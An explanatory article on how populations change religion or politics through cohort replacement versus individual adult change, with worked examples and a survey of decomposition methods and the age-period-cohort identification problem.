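# Cohort replacement and individual defection in religious and political change

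## Two ways a population can change its religion or politics

A population's religion or politics can change through individual defection or cohort replacement. In individual defection, a person abandons a religion or party. In cohort replacement, older people die and younger people with different habits reach adulthood, so the average changes even if nobody abandons anything. Sociologists, demographers and political scientists use the distinction to study, for example, the decline of churchgoing in Europe and the move of the white American South from the Democrats to the Republicans. Both processes can happen at once, so researchers usually ask how much each contributed.

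Two imagined towns make the difference plain. Ashby and Barton each have 1,000 adults, spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80. In each town 600 adults go to church every week, the same share at every age. Over the next fifteen years the oldest 250 adults die in both towns and 250 young people turn 20. (To keep the sums easy, nobody dies before 80 and nobody moves house.)

| | Ashby | Barton |
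|---|---|---|
| Churchgoers at the start, of 1,000 adults | 600 | 600 |
| Churchgoers who die | 150 | 150 |
| Surviving adults who stop going | 100 | 0 |
| Churchgoers among the 250 new adults | 150 | 50 |
| Churchgoers at the end, of 1,000 adults | 500 | 500 |

Churchgoing fell from 60 to 50 percent over fifteen years in both Ashby and Barton. In Ashby, young people entered adulthood attending church at the same rate as their elders, but 100 older adults stopped going. In Barton, every adult who lived through the fifteen years kept their old habit, and most of the young never started going. Only people in Ashby can name neighbours who quit in middle age.

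### Cohorts, effects and kinds of data

A birth cohort is a set of people born in the same year or span of years, whom researchers follow as they age. Demographers usually define cohorts by a fixed span, such as the decade between censuses. Other social scientists more often define them by events, according to Historical Statistics of the United States, which gives the example of the "Depression-era generation", born from about 1910 to about 1925. Defining a cohort by an event assumes that the event shaped its members, which is often what a researcher wants to find out.

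An age effect is a change, such as wrinkles, that comes with growing older, whatever the year of birth. A period effect is a change in all cohorts caused by the events or conditions of a given time. Most Americans, young and old, have become more accepting of same-sex marriage over the last half century, an example from Macmillan Learning's *Young Adults' Social-Political Beliefs Differ From Those of Their Elders*. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. Barton has a cohort effect, and Ashby has a period effect if the 100 quitters came from all ages. An age effect alone would not have changed either total, because in a population with a steady age structure, each person who ages out of a habit is replaced by a younger person who has it. The three effects are harder to separate in real data, because a person's age is always the year minus the birth year.

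Much of the evidence comes from repeated cross-sections, surveys that put the same question to a fresh sample each time. The best-known American example is the General Social Survey, which has interviewed adults since 1972. A researcher can still follow a cohort through the different samples. People born in 1950, for example, are 30 in a 1980 sample and 50 in a 2000 sample. Following cohorts this way is enough to distinguish the two towns, because among the 750 adults who survive the fifteen years, churchgoing stays at 60 percent in Barton and drops to 47 percent in Ashby. Linear decomposition, a method of the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, builds on this sort of comparison. A panel survey interviews the same people again, so in Ashby it would identify the individuals who quit. A survey can also ask adults about their upbringing, such as which religion they grew up in. Researchers can then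 compare childhood and the present from one interview, though the answers rest on memory and do not by themselves date any change.

Ashby's loss of 100 churchgoers among the survivors is a net figure. It could mean that 100 people quit and nobody started, or that 180 quit and 80 started. Gross change, which counts every move, is 100 in the first case and 260 in the second, but a repeated cross-section gives 47 percent in both. Barton's survivors might likewise include 80 people who quit and 80 who started. A flat line for a cohort is therefore weak evidence that its members did not change, and checking this requires a panel survey.

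A cohort's average can change even when none of its members do. If 60 of 100 people aged 70 go to church, and 10 of the churchgoers and 20 of the others die in the next ten years, 50 of the 70 survivors will be churchgoers. The cohort will look more devout because the share of churchgoers will have risen from 60 to 71 percent. Migration can have the same effect.

### Mannheim and Ryder on why new people matter

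In *The Problem of Generations* (1928), the sociologist Karl Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lives for ever and none follows it. Such a society would lack what he called "fresh contact", the meeting of new people with a culture that others built up. Newcomers keep some of that culture, rework some and drop the rest. Deaths also allow a society to forget, and he thought that people who never died would have to learn to forget in some other way.

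Adults have fresh contacts too, and Mannheim's examples included the peasant who moves to town, the emigrant and the social climber. He granted that these people change visibly, but thought the change less radical than the arrival of a new person, because adults bring their earlier experience with them. He argued that first impressions settle into a "natural view of the world", and that people interpret later experiences through it, even if they spend their lives rejecting it. In his account, children absorb much of this view from their surroundings without being taught it, and real questioning starts at about 17. As a rough gauge of when the early view becomes fixed, he cited the linguist Antoine Meillet's claim that a person's dialect does not change after 25. The analogy with speech is suggestive, but the essay offers no survey evidence about belief.

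Mannheim made more careful claims about generations than later popular accounts do. He denied that the young are naturally progressive, citing the German student associations of his day, parts of which stood to the right of the old liberals. He also denied that a shared birth year is enough to form a generation. Around 1800, young peasants in remote parts of Germany did not experience the same upheavals as urban youth of the same age. The young people who did experience them split into romantic conservatives and liberal rationalists. He called such opposed camps "generation units". He thought that not every cohort develops its own style, and that cohorts are more likely to do so when society changes fast. He added that older people also become more receptive to the young in such times. This matters for the two towns because replacement can then set off change among adults who were there all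 along.

Norman Ryder's 1965 article *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, reprinted as Ryder (1985), carried the argument into demography. Ryder called the constant turnover of people "demographic metabolism". Each year's new cohort is both a possible threat to stability and an opportunity for change. Cohorts differ because the content of schooling changes, peers socialize one another, and each cohort lives through different historical events. In *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, Fosse and Winship (2023) restate his central insight that the make-up of a population can change without any individual changing. They distinguish changes *of* individuals from changes *in* individuals.

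Ryder went further and claimed that a society of immortals "would resemble a stagnant pond". The demographer Wolfgang Lutz (2013), in *Demographic Metabolism*, quotes the line and disputes it. He argues that such a society would stagnate only if adults were rigid, and that people who went on learning could transform it. For Lutz, how much adults change depends on the trait. A person's highest level of schooling hardly ever changes after early adulthood, while employment changes throughout working life. Much of the dispute between replacement and defection is about where religion and party fall between those two, which is an empirical question.

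Neither mechanism explains what caused the change. According to an essay at History News Network, some nineteenth-century writers thought new generations caused historical change, while others thought generations differed because events had shaped them. A finding that Barton's decline came entirely from replacement would fit either view, and it wouldn't explain why young people stayed away from church.

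### When attitudes set

Researchers have proposed several accounts of how open people are to change at different ages. According to the persistence view, attitudes acquired before adulthood resist change for the rest of a person's life. *Opening "Openness to Change"*, an article in *Political Research Quarterly*, traces this view to *The American Voter*, a 1960 study. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people are highly susceptible to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, but their susceptibility then drops steeply and stays low. Under increasing persistence, people gradually become more resistant to change from youth to old age. Under lifelong openness, age makes no difference to how open people are to change.

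Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested the impressionable years hypothesis against the increasing persistence hypothesis, using American election panels from 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980. People's answers can vary between interviews even when their opinions haven't changed, so Krosnick and Alwin fitted models that estimate the unreliability of the questions separately from the stability of the attitudes. The results favoured the first hypothesis and counted against the second. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026), a survey of the question, calls this a reasonable level of support, which seems about right. Because the panels ran for four years at most, they are evidence of how much people of different ages change over a few years, but much weaker evidence of whether those changes last.

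The young change more, perhaps because they encounter more that could change them, such as a first job or a new town, or perhaps because they give more weight to the same news. If the first explanation is right, a 50-year-old whose surroundings changed as much would change as much. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tests the two explanations with Watergate, the scandal that brought down President Nixon, as an event to which young and old had equal exposure. Young adults were still more sensitive to it, which supports the second explanation, at least for one very large scandal.

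Even a strong form of the impressionable years hypothesis would not rule out a case like Ashby, though. Ashby's 100 quitters came from 450 surviving churchgoers over fifteen years, or under 2 percent of the remaining churchgoers each year. A panel that followed them for four years would find more than nine in ten still attending, and a researcher could fairly call their habits stable. Existing adults greatly outnumber the young people entering adulthood, so a small decline in churchgoing among them can change the total as much as a large decline among the young.

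### Changing as an adult and departing from one's parents

It is easy to confuse whether adults changed their religion or politics with whether people departed from those of their parents. The word "generation" adds to the confusion because it can refer to a place in a family or in a society's history. In the sense that Mannheim made standard, a generation is defined in relation to society rather than the family, as Jureit (2017) notes.

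No adult in Barton started or stopped going to church. But Barton's adults raised the 250 newcomers, and 60 percent of those adults go to church. If churchgoers have as many children as other people, about 150 of the newcomers had churchgoing parents. Only 50 newcomers go to church, so at least 100 of those raised by churchgoers do not.

A generation can reach adulthood attending church less than its parents in two ways. The parents may have taken their children every Sunday until the children, at 16 or so, refused to go, in which case the children individually defected from their upbringing. Or the parents may have gone alone, so the children never had a habit to abandon. Adult surveys cannot separate the two. The General Social Survey interviews people aged 18 and over, and one study of its trends, *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, also leaves out 18- and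 19-year-olds to keep the age groups neat. Someone who left a church at 16 appears in such data as a person without the habit, and counts towards a difference between cohorts. Researchers therefore need questions about upbringing and evidence on the age at which people leave. They also need a separate term, "adult defection", for abandonment after about age 20.

A generation later, the newcomers have children, and only a fifth of these parents go to church. If the children copy their parents exactly, 20 percent of them will go to church as adults, and they will replace a dying generation in which 60 percent went. Churchgoing keeps falling even though no adult has quit and no child differs from their parents in churchgoing.

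Something similar could happen in Ashby. Suppose the people who quit church there include parents whose small children now grow up without it. Twenty years later, those children appear in surveys as a less religious cohort. Cohort replacement in one period can therefore be the delayed result of adult defection in an earlier one, and a study that begins too late will miss the defection.

### Speed and reversal

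Replacement can change a population only so fast. In Barton one adult in sixty is new each year, so even if no newcomer went to church, the share of churchgoers could fall by only one percentage point a year. By contrast, Ashby could lose its 100 churchgoers in a single winter. The limit on replacement depends on how long people live. Mannheim reports that the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte used this point to argue that longer lives would slow progress and shorter ones would speed it up.

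Cohort replacement is slow, but it can continue changing a population for decades. If 20 percent of each new cohort in Barton goes to church and adults keep their habits, the town's figure will fall from 50 percent to 40, then 30, then 20 over another forty-five years. We can make that forecast today. IIASA's *Demographic metabolism*, a page from the Austrian institute where Lutz developed his theory, recommends the approach for this reason and uses growing tolerance as its example. The forecast is reliable only to the extent that people keep the beliefs they form in youth.

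The two towns differ just as much in how quickly they can recover. Ashby's 100 quitters are still alive, so if they return next Easter, the town is back at 60 percent. Suppose a revival among the young in Barton brings every cohort after the first fifteen years back to 60 percent. Barton still stays at 50 percent until year 60, when members of the lapsed cohort start to reach 80, and it does not recover fully until year 75.

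Both of these tendencies have exceptions. If Barton's missing churchgoers took up religion at 40, the recovery would come much sooner. And change among adults can last as long as any cohort difference, as it can with the shift towards accepting same-sex marriage, which took place over decades among Americans of all ages.

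## Splitting a trend into replacement and individual change

Repeated cross-sections are enough to estimate how much of a trend came from cohort replacement and how much from change within cohorts. Researchers usually graph the cohorts before running a regression, because some patterns that are obvious on a graph would distort the regression.

The analysis starts with a table of averages that has a row for each age group and a column for each survey year. *Cohort Analysis* (Mason and Wolfinger, 2001) uses a table showing the percentage of Americans who called themselves "very happy". Each row covers people of the same age in different years, and each column compares age groups in a single year. The diagonals follow birth cohorts, since people aged 20 to 29 in 1973 were 30 to 39 in 1983. The diagonals match cohorts neatly only if each age group spans as many years as the gap between surveys.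 Otherwise it is easier to group respondents by birth year, calculated by subtracting their age from the survey year.

### One line per cohort

In the simplest cohort graph, the horizontal axis is the survey year, the vertical axis is the outcome, such as the percentage who go to church, and each birth cohort has its own line. *Is the United States a Counterexample to the Secularization Thesis?* (Voas and Chaves 2015) begins with graphs of this kind, in which each line usually covers ten years of births.

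Flat cohort lines at different heights suggest replacement. The population's average can still fall steadily, because the cohorts with the highest lines die out and new lines start at the bottom. Barton would have flat lines at 60 percent for its older cohorts and another at 20 percent for the newcomers. Parallel falling lines suggest that people changed. In Ashby, the lines of the surviving cohorts would drop from 60 percent to 47.

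In real graphs, the lines are often both separated and tilted, which means both processes are at work. If younger cohorts fall faster than older ones, the lines fan out. If every line jumps in the same survey, either something happened that year or the questionnaire changed.

Other researchers arrange the same numbers differently, so the meaning of a slope depends on the axes. Kaufmann, Goujon and Skirbekk (2012), in *The end of secularization in Europe?*, put the decade of birth on the horizontal axis and draw a line for each survey. Under pure replacement, the lines would coincide, because each cohort would give the same answers in every survey. A vertical gap between the lines means that cohorts changed.

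Two surveys allow a rougher comparison. In *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2008), the statistician Andrew Gelman starts from a 2006 graph of party identification by age, in which young voters lean Democratic and middle-aged voters lean Republican. He suggests drawing the same graph for 2002. If the 36-year-olds of 2002 match the 40-year-olds of 2006, and the rest of the curve shifts the same way, the pattern follows birth cohorts. If 40-year-olds look alike in both years, it follows age. Four years is a short gap, and Gelman would want to see a consistent shift over time before calling it a cohort effect.

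Fosse and Winship plotted how strongly Americans identify with a party, on a scale from 0 to 3, against age for 24 five-year birth cohorts. The lines cross so often that little is clear except that they probably rise with age. When they separated the trends from the fluctuations mathematically, Fosse and Winship found a steep decline from one cohort to the next and a strong rise within cohorts.

### Firebaugh's linear decomposition

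Firebaugh's method reduces the graph to two numbers. The researcher regresses the outcome on survey year and birth year:

$$y = \alpha + \beta_1 \times \text{survey year} + \beta_2 \times \text{birth year} + \text{error}$$

The year slope, $\beta_1$, is the amount by which a cohort's average changes each year. The birth-year slope, $\beta_2$, is the difference, within the same survey, between people born one year apart. Averaging the equation over everyone in a survey gives the population's average as $\alpha$, plus $\beta_1$ times the year, plus $\beta_2$ times the mean birth year. Subtracting the first survey's average from the last then leaves two parts:

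$$\text{within-cohort part} = \beta_1 \times \text{years elapsed}$$

$$\text{replacement part} = \beta_2 \times \text{rise in mean birth year}$$

In an invented example, a country's weekly churchgoing rate falls from 45 percent in 1990 to 28.5 percent in 2020, while the mean birth year of its adults rises from 1945 to 1972. The regression gives a year slope of −0.10 points and a birth-year slope of −0.50 points.

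| | Slope, in points | Multiplied by | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-cohort part | −0.10 | 30 years elapsed | −3.0 |
| Replacement part | −0.50 | 27-year rise in mean birth year | −13.5 |
| Total | | | −16.5 |

Replacement accounts for 13.5 of the 16.5 points, or 82 percent. On a graph of this country, the lines for successive decades of birth would be five points apart, and each would fall three points over the thirty years.

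The mean birth year rose by 27 years rather than 30 because the population's mean age rose from 45 to 48. The mean birth year is the survey year minus the mean age, so it would have risen by one year per calendar year if the mean age had stayed the same.

The mean age usually changes much less than the mean birth year, so ageing has little effect on averages. In *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, Davis (2010) found that survey year had a correlation of 0.025 with age and 0.507 with birth year in the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2008. He compares ageing to people climbing a fixed ladder, and replacement to people standing still on a rising escalator.

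A steep birth-year slope doesn't guarantee a large replacement part either. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* illustrates the general point with poverty. Race might explain much of who is poor in a given year, but the change in a country's racial make-up between two years might explain little of the change in its poverty rate. In the imaginary country, the birth-year slope would be just as steep over five years as over thirty, but the mean birth year would rise by only about 4.5 years, so replacement would account for a drop of little more than two points.

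Researchers must also decide how much weight to give each survey. Voas and Chaves ran the regression on the average for each combination of survey year and birth year, and weighted each average by that birth year's share of the survey's respondents. This stops a year with a large sample from dominating. They also halved the weights for the General Social Survey up to 1991, because it ran in most years during that period and every other year later.

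*Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau* calls the within-cohort part "conversion", and Voas and Chaves call it the "individual change component". Both names can mislead, because this part is a net figure, like Ashby's 100 quitters. The slopes can also have other interpretations, since people born earlier are also older.

### Shares above 100 percent

Suppose the imaginary country's year slope had been +0.10 instead of −0.10, so that each cohort became slightly more devout. The within-cohort part would be +3.0 points and replacement would still be −13.5, so churchgoing would fall by 10.5 points. Replacement would account for 129 percent of that fall. The share exceeds 100 percent because existing adults would offset 3 of the 13.5 points lost through replacement.

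The percentage becomes less useful as the two parts get closer to cancelling out. With a year slope of +0.40, the parts would be +12.0 and −13.5, the total would fall by only 1.5 points, and replacement would account for 900 percent of the fall. With a year slope of +0.45, the total would not change and the percentage would be undefined. Voas and Chaves therefore advise against calculating a share when the parts have opposite signs, and treat the replacement part as an estimate of what would have happened without the change within cohorts. In their American data on strong religious affiliation, replacement contributed −18.1 points between 1974 and 2014, although the observed fall was only 5.6 points.

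A stable average can hide a lot of replacement in the same way. In the case with a year slope of +0.45, the average held steady even though each new cohort was less religious than the one before.

### The Kitagawa method

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 that splits a difference between two averages without a regression. The researcher divides the population into groups and records each group's share of the population, $s$, and its average, $y$, at two dates:

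$$\bar y_2-\bar y_1=\sum_g (s_{g2}-s_{g1})\,\frac{y_{g1}+y_{g2}}{2}+\sum_g (y_{g2}-y_{g1})\,\frac{s_{g1}+s_{g2}}{2}$$

The first sum is the part due to changes in the sizes of the groups, and the second is the part due to changes within them. Economists use a regression-based method with the same aim, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, and some recent papers combine the two methods' names. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the methods coincide only in special circumstances.

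The result depends on how we group people. If we divide Barton by age, the group sizes do not change, because the town always has the same number of people in their twenties, thirties and so on. The whole ten-point fall therefore appears in the second sum, as if people had changed, although no adult did. To measure replacement, we have to group people by birth cohort. But then the newcomers have no average at the first date and the dead have none at the second, so the formula needs extra terms.

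*Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* (Keskintürk 2026) describes a method similar to Kitagawa's that adds terms for cohorts that enter and leave. It gives the expected answers for the two towns. In Barton, newcomers are a quarter of the population and 20 percent of them attend church, so they add 5 points of churchgoing. Deaths remove 15, so replacement contributes −10 points and change within cohorts contributes nothing. In Ashby, newcomers add 15 points and deaths remove 15, so the ten-point fall comes entirely from change among the survivors.

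Keskintürk applies the method to American support for laws against interracial marriage, using the General Social Survey in five-year bands. The table shows the first four steps, in percentage points. The interaction is what remains when a cohort's size and opinions change at the same time.

| | Total change | Replacement | Within cohorts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early to late 1970s | −4.5 | −1.8 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
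| Late 1970s to early 1980s | −4.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Early to late 1980s | −4.1 | −2.5 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | −6.9 | −2.5 | −4.3 | −0.2 |

Support fell by about 20 points over the four steps. Replacement accounts for roughly 11 of those points and change within cohorts for 9. Firebaugh's method would miss the jump in within-cohort change at the end because it reports a single pair of slopes for the whole period. But it would be less sensitive to sampling noise, which probably explains some of the unevenness in the table. I expect the two methods to agree fairly well when trends are linear and samples are large.

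Both methods add up replacement and change within cohorts as separate quantities. Keskintürk explicitly assumes that one cohort's average does not depend on the size of another. Mannheim suggested that older people become more receptive to the young in fast-changing times, which would violate this assumption. If grandparents dropped their objections to interracial marriage because of their grandchildren, this would appear in the table as change within cohorts, even though it would not have happened without the younger cohort.

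### A speed test

A quick calculation can sometimes show that replacement was too slow to explain a trend. Each year, replacement moves an average by the share of adults replaced multiplied by the gap between the newcomers and the people who leave. In a steady population with sixty years of adult life, newcomers replace about 1.7 percent of adults each year. If the gap is 40 points, as it is in Barton, replacement moves the average by about 0.7 points a year. If the average changes much faster than that, individual adults must have changed.

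Voas and Chaves estimate that replacement lowered religious affiliation in Britain by 21.3 points over thirty years, or about 0.7 points a year, which is consistent with these assumptions.

We can apply the speed test to the last row of Keskintürk's table, where support for laws against interracial marriage fell by 6.9 points in about five years. Most people dying at that time were born early in the century, and in the early 1970s about 48 percent of those born between 1905 and 1914 supported such laws. Even if no newcomers supported them, the gap between the two groups would have been around 50 points, so replacement could have removed only about 4 points in five years. Unless the surveys were badly off, the other 3 points or so must have come from change among people who were already adults. The full decomposition gives a larger figure of 4.3 points for that change.

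The test can show that a trend is too fast for replacement alone, but it can't show that replacement caused a slower one. Ashby and Barton both lose ten points in fifteen years, a speed that replacement could easily produce, yet replacement has no effect in Ashby. The turnover rate also depends on the population. Davis suggests that schools would be a good place to study cohort replacement, since their students change quickly while the mean age barely moves. A four-year college replaces about a quarter of its students each year, so a 40-point gap between entering and leaving students could change its average by ten points a year without any individual student changing.

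### Curves, short series and small samples

The regression fits straight lines, so it can mislead when the pace of change varies. Voas and Chaves found that strong religious affiliation rose by about ten points in every American cohort between roughly 1978 and 1988, and changed little within cohorts after that. Fitting one year slope to the data from 1974 to 2014 spreads that decade's rise over forty years. When they started the series in 1988, the year slope dropped from 0.31 to 0.09 points.

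A basic check is to add the two parts and compare the sum with the observed change. In Voas and Chaves's results, the sum is usually within a percentage point of the observed change. But this agreement is weak evidence that the trends were straight. If every cohort's churchgoing dropped by ten points and then recovered, the year slope would be about zero and the sum would still match the observed change, although a graph would show the dip.

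Another remedy is to use dummy variables, which estimate a separate level for each group instead of assuming a linear trend across groups. Davis used 24 of them for survey years and 13 for cohorts. He also dropped respondents aged 18 to 24, because some habits follow a different course at those ages. Going to bars, for example, becomes more common until about age 25 and less common afterwards.

I think short series cause more trouble than curves, because the problem is less obvious. In the imaginary country, replacement would lower churchgoing by about two points in five years, but the difference between two surveys of 1,500 people each would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Even seventeen years may be too few. Firebaugh and his colleague Brian Harley used linear decomposition on American church attendance from 1972 to 1989 and concluded that the differences between cohorts came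 from age. Voas and Chaves, with another quarter of a century of data, argue that age alone can no longer explain them. They do not think Firebaugh and Harley made an error. The earlier reading was plausible given the data available at the time.

The first and last surveys also have too much influence on the observed change. Voas and Chaves left out the 1972 General Social Survey when they studied attendance, because its sample seemed unusually religious and would have exaggerated the decline. They also averaged the first two and last two surveys in each series. For a survey run every two years from 1980 to 2012, this gives the change from 1981 to 2011, which they multiplied by 32/30 to cover the full period.

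Small samples are a particular problem for graphs. A survey of 1,500 people contains perhaps 200 from each decade of birth, and a percentage based on 200 people has a margin of error of about seven points. The oldest cohorts can be much smaller. In Keskintürk's first band, support for laws against interracial marriage was 100 percent among people born in the early 1880s, but there were only five of them. Voas and Chaves plotted an American cohort in a given year only if it had at least 100 respondents, and they smoothed the lines with a three-survey moving average. Smoothing makes gradual trends easier to see but blurs sudden changes, so it helps to look at the raw points as well.

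### Changed questions

A changed questionnaire can make it look as though a whole population changed its mind. In 1991 the Australian census replaced a blank space for religion with check-boxes for the main denominations, and the number of native-born Presbyterians aged 20 and over rose by a third from the previous census. A religious revival is an unlikely explanation for the rise. But a change in the question lifts every line on a cohort graph at once, as a real period effect would, and appears in the regression as change within cohorts.

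Switching from interviewers to postal questionnaires can do the same. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (2026) discusses a Japanese panel in which people recruited in 2007 handed their questionnaires to a visiting interviewer, while those recruited in 2011 returned theirs by mail. If the method shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, adjusting within either group cannot remove the shift. The study's groups are defined by recruitment year rather than birth cohort, but a survey that changes its method partway through has the same problem.

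The safest remedy is to compare only surveys that asked the question in the same way. New Zealand changed the answer format for religion in its 1986 census, and the number of people reporting no religion rose substantially, so Voas and Chaves did not use earlier censuses. A survey organisation that plans to change a question can measure the shift directly by asking a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one.

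Changing who can take part in a survey has similar effects. The General Social Survey began interviewing in Spanish in 2006. Davis found that 45 percent of respondents with Mexican, Puerto Rican, Spanish or other Spanish backgrounds in 2006 and 2008 took the interview in Spanish, and earlier samples would presumably have missed many of them.

### Migration, fertility and mortality

A cohort's membership also changes as people immigrate or die. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people born in the 1980s go to church, and that 200 immigrants of the same age arrive, 140 of whom go to church. The share of the cohort that goes to church rises from 30 percent to about 37 percent. Nobody has become more religious, but the regression counts the rise as within-cohort change.

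Voas and Chaves dealt with this by restricting most of their samples to people born in the country. British surveys did not record country of birth until recently, so for Britain they used white respondents as a proxy for the native-born, which leaves out British-born minorities and keeps white immigrants. Restricting the sample also means that the result no longer describes the whole population, so it is sensible to run the analysis with and without the restriction, as they did for the United States.

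Fertility affects the replacement part of the trend. If 50 religious couples have an average of 2.4 children, 50 secular couples have an average of 1.6, and every child copies their parents, then 120 of the 200 children will be religious. The religious share rises from 50 percent to 60 percent in one generation. The regression correctly counts this rise as replacement, but it would be wrong to infer that young people had turned to religion.

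Fertility and migration can greatly affect the size of religious groups. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research that attributes three-quarters of the growth of conservative Protestant denominations in the United States, relative to liberal ones, to higher fertility rather than conversion. They also cite evidence that Hispanic immigration and the immigrants' higher fertility made up for American Catholicism's large net losses of members. To track these effects, demographers use cohort-component projections, which divide the population by age, sex and religion and apply separate rates of birth, death, migration and religious switching to each group. Kaufmann and colleagues made such projections for Austria, Switzerland and Spain.

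When less devout people die earlier, their cohort looks more devout as it ages, which hides some of the decline caused by adults leaving religion. Voas and Chaves excluded people aged 85 and over, partly because samples at those ages may be unrepresentative. Differences in who agrees to an interview can bias the results in the same way. Gummer (2019), in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change*, found that nonresponse caused only a slight and fairly stable distortion in the mix of birth cohorts in the American and German general social surveys between 1980 and 2012. This supports estimates of the mean birth year, but a survey with the right number of people born in the 1960s could still have too many churchgoers among them.

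## Ruling out other readings: the age, period and cohort problem

Linear decomposition can show that older cohorts are more religious than younger ones, but it can't show why. In any one survey, the people born earliest are also the oldest. They may be devout because they grew up in a devout time, or because religion appeals more to people as they age. If age is the reason, today's young people may become devout later, and the gap between young and old isn't evidence of a difference between generations.

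### Why the data cannot decide

Suppose that churchgoing depends on age, period and cohort, each along a straight line:

$$y = \mu + a \times \text{age} + p \times \text{survey year} + c \times \text{birth year}$$

Substituting survey year minus birth year for age gives

$$y = \mu + (a + p) \times \text{survey year} + (c - a) \times \text{birth year}$$

This is Firebaugh's regression again, with a year slope of $a + p$ and a birth-year slope of $c - a$. The identification problem is that these two slopes can't determine three unknowns. We can add any number to $a$ and $c$, subtract it from $p$, and get exactly the same predictions.

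In the imaginary country, the year slope was −0.10 and the birth-year slope −0.50. At least two very different stories fit those numbers.

| | Age slope, $a$ | Period slope, $p$ | Cohort slope, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generational reading | 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Ageing reading | +0.50 | −0.60 | 0 |

Under the generational reading, people mostly keep the habits they grew up with, and each birth year is half a point less devout than the one before. Under the ageing reading, generations do not differ. Ageing makes everyone half a point more religious each year, while social change makes everyone less religious by slightly more than that.

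The two readings predict the same figures, so a larger sample wouldn't help us choose between them. Over thirty years, people born in 1945 lose 3 points under the generational reading. Under the ageing reading, they gain 15 points from growing older and lose 18 from the period effect, also a net loss of 3. In a single survey, 25-year-olds are 20 points below 65-year-olds under both readings, because they were born forty years later in the generational reading and because they are forty years younger in the ageing reading.

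The choice between the generational and ageing readings changes the forecast. If whatever lowers churchgoing in every cohort had stopped in 2020, churchgoing would keep falling by about 0.45 points a year under the generational reading, as devout cohorts died, but would stop falling at once under the ageing reading. Replacement accounts for 82 percent of the past decline under both readings, but only in an accounting sense. Under the ageing reading, the people dying are more devout than the newcomers simply because they are older.

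Panel data have the same problem. Fosse and Winship (2019) point out in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that following one cohort over time gives the sum of the age and period slopes, so a panel of people born in 1945 would show the same loss of 0.10 points a year under both readings.

Held and Riebler (2013), in *Comment on "Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach"*, call it a misconception that the age, period and cohort problem is a shortcoming of current statistical methods. Voas and Chaves quote the sociologist Norval Glenn, who described the search for a mechanical solution as "repeated attempts to do something that is logically impossible".

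### What the data do settle

The problem affects only the straight-line slopes. Changing the age slope tilts the whole age curve but cannot create or remove a bend. If cohorts born before 1945 differ by two points per decade and those born afterwards differ by eight, the break at 1945 appears in every reading. *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023* follows the statistician Theodore Holford's method of reporting the curvatures, which stay the same whatever constraint the researcher chooses for the slopes.

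The data also rule out some combinations of slopes. In the imaginary country, the cohort slope is always half a point below the age slope, so ageing can't make people less religious while later birth makes them more so. The three slopes also can't all be positive. The data allow four of the eight possible combinations of positive and negative slopes. Fosse and Winship show that the data always allow between two and four.

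Straight-line forecasts are safe too, in a limited sense. Every reading predicts the same future as long as all the trends continue.

### Estimators and their hidden assumptions

A researcher who wants a single answer has to add an assumption. The most common approach is to leave out age, period or cohort, and Fosse and Winship list both Firebaugh's work and Voas and Chaves's as examples. Leaving out age assumes that the age curve has no slope and no bends. Researchers can test for bends, and Fosse and Winship think they always should. Voas and Chaves do argue separately that age does not explain the gaps between cohorts.

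Equality constraints were the usual method in the 1970s and 1980s. The researcher assumes that two groups, usually adjacent ones, have the same effect, as one study of tuberculosis did for children aged 5 to 9 and 10 to 14. Even this small assumption determines the rest of the results. If we assume that being 30 to 34 has the same effect on churchgoing as being 35 to 39, the age slope in the imaginary country must be zero, which gives the generational reading. If we instead assume that people born in 1950–54 are no different from those born in 1955–59, the cohort slope must be zero, which gives the ageing reading. Both models fit the data equally well.

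Small errors in the assumption also add up over a lifetime. If ageing really adds one point over the five years between those age groups, the assumption makes the age slope wrong by 0.2 points a year, or 12 points over sixty years of adult life. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), which studies Puerto Rico's fertility decline, points out that Bayesian models also need constraints, which should rest on theory because they change the coefficients.

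From all the sets of coefficients that fit the data equally well, the intrinsic estimator automatically selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. Nothing about churchgoing makes small coefficients more likely to be true. For the imaginary country, a simplified version that uses only the slopes gives +0.13 for age, −0.23 for period and −0.37 for cohort.

The answer also depends on how the researcher codes the variables. If we measure birth year in two-year steps but age and survey year in single years, the cohort coefficient doubles, so keeping it small matters more. The same rule then gives slopes of +0.32, −0.42 and −0.18 per year, which halves the cohort slope even though the data haven't changed.

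The real estimator uses categories rather than slopes, but it has the same weakness. The sociologist Liying Luo showed in *Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach* (2013) that its hidden constraint depends on the number of age, period and cohort categories, and concluded that it "cannot and should not be used" to estimate the three effects. *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes* (Luo, Hodges and colleagues, 2014) found that the choice of coding scheme strongly affects its results. Yang and Land (2013), two of the method's main proponents, replied that they had never presented it as a "magic bullet" and had been clear about when a full three-factor model is appropriate. That is a reasonable defence of what they wrote, but it gives no reason to believe a particular set of estimates.

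Hierarchical models treat periods and cohorts as random departures from an average, as an education researcher might treat schools. These models still impose a constraint, though some researchers have thought that the identification problem has gone away because statistical software produces estimates without an error message. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (Luo and Hodges, 2019) proves that when a model treats one of the three effects as random, it forces that effect's slope to zero. With two random effects, the constraint depends on the sizes of the bends.

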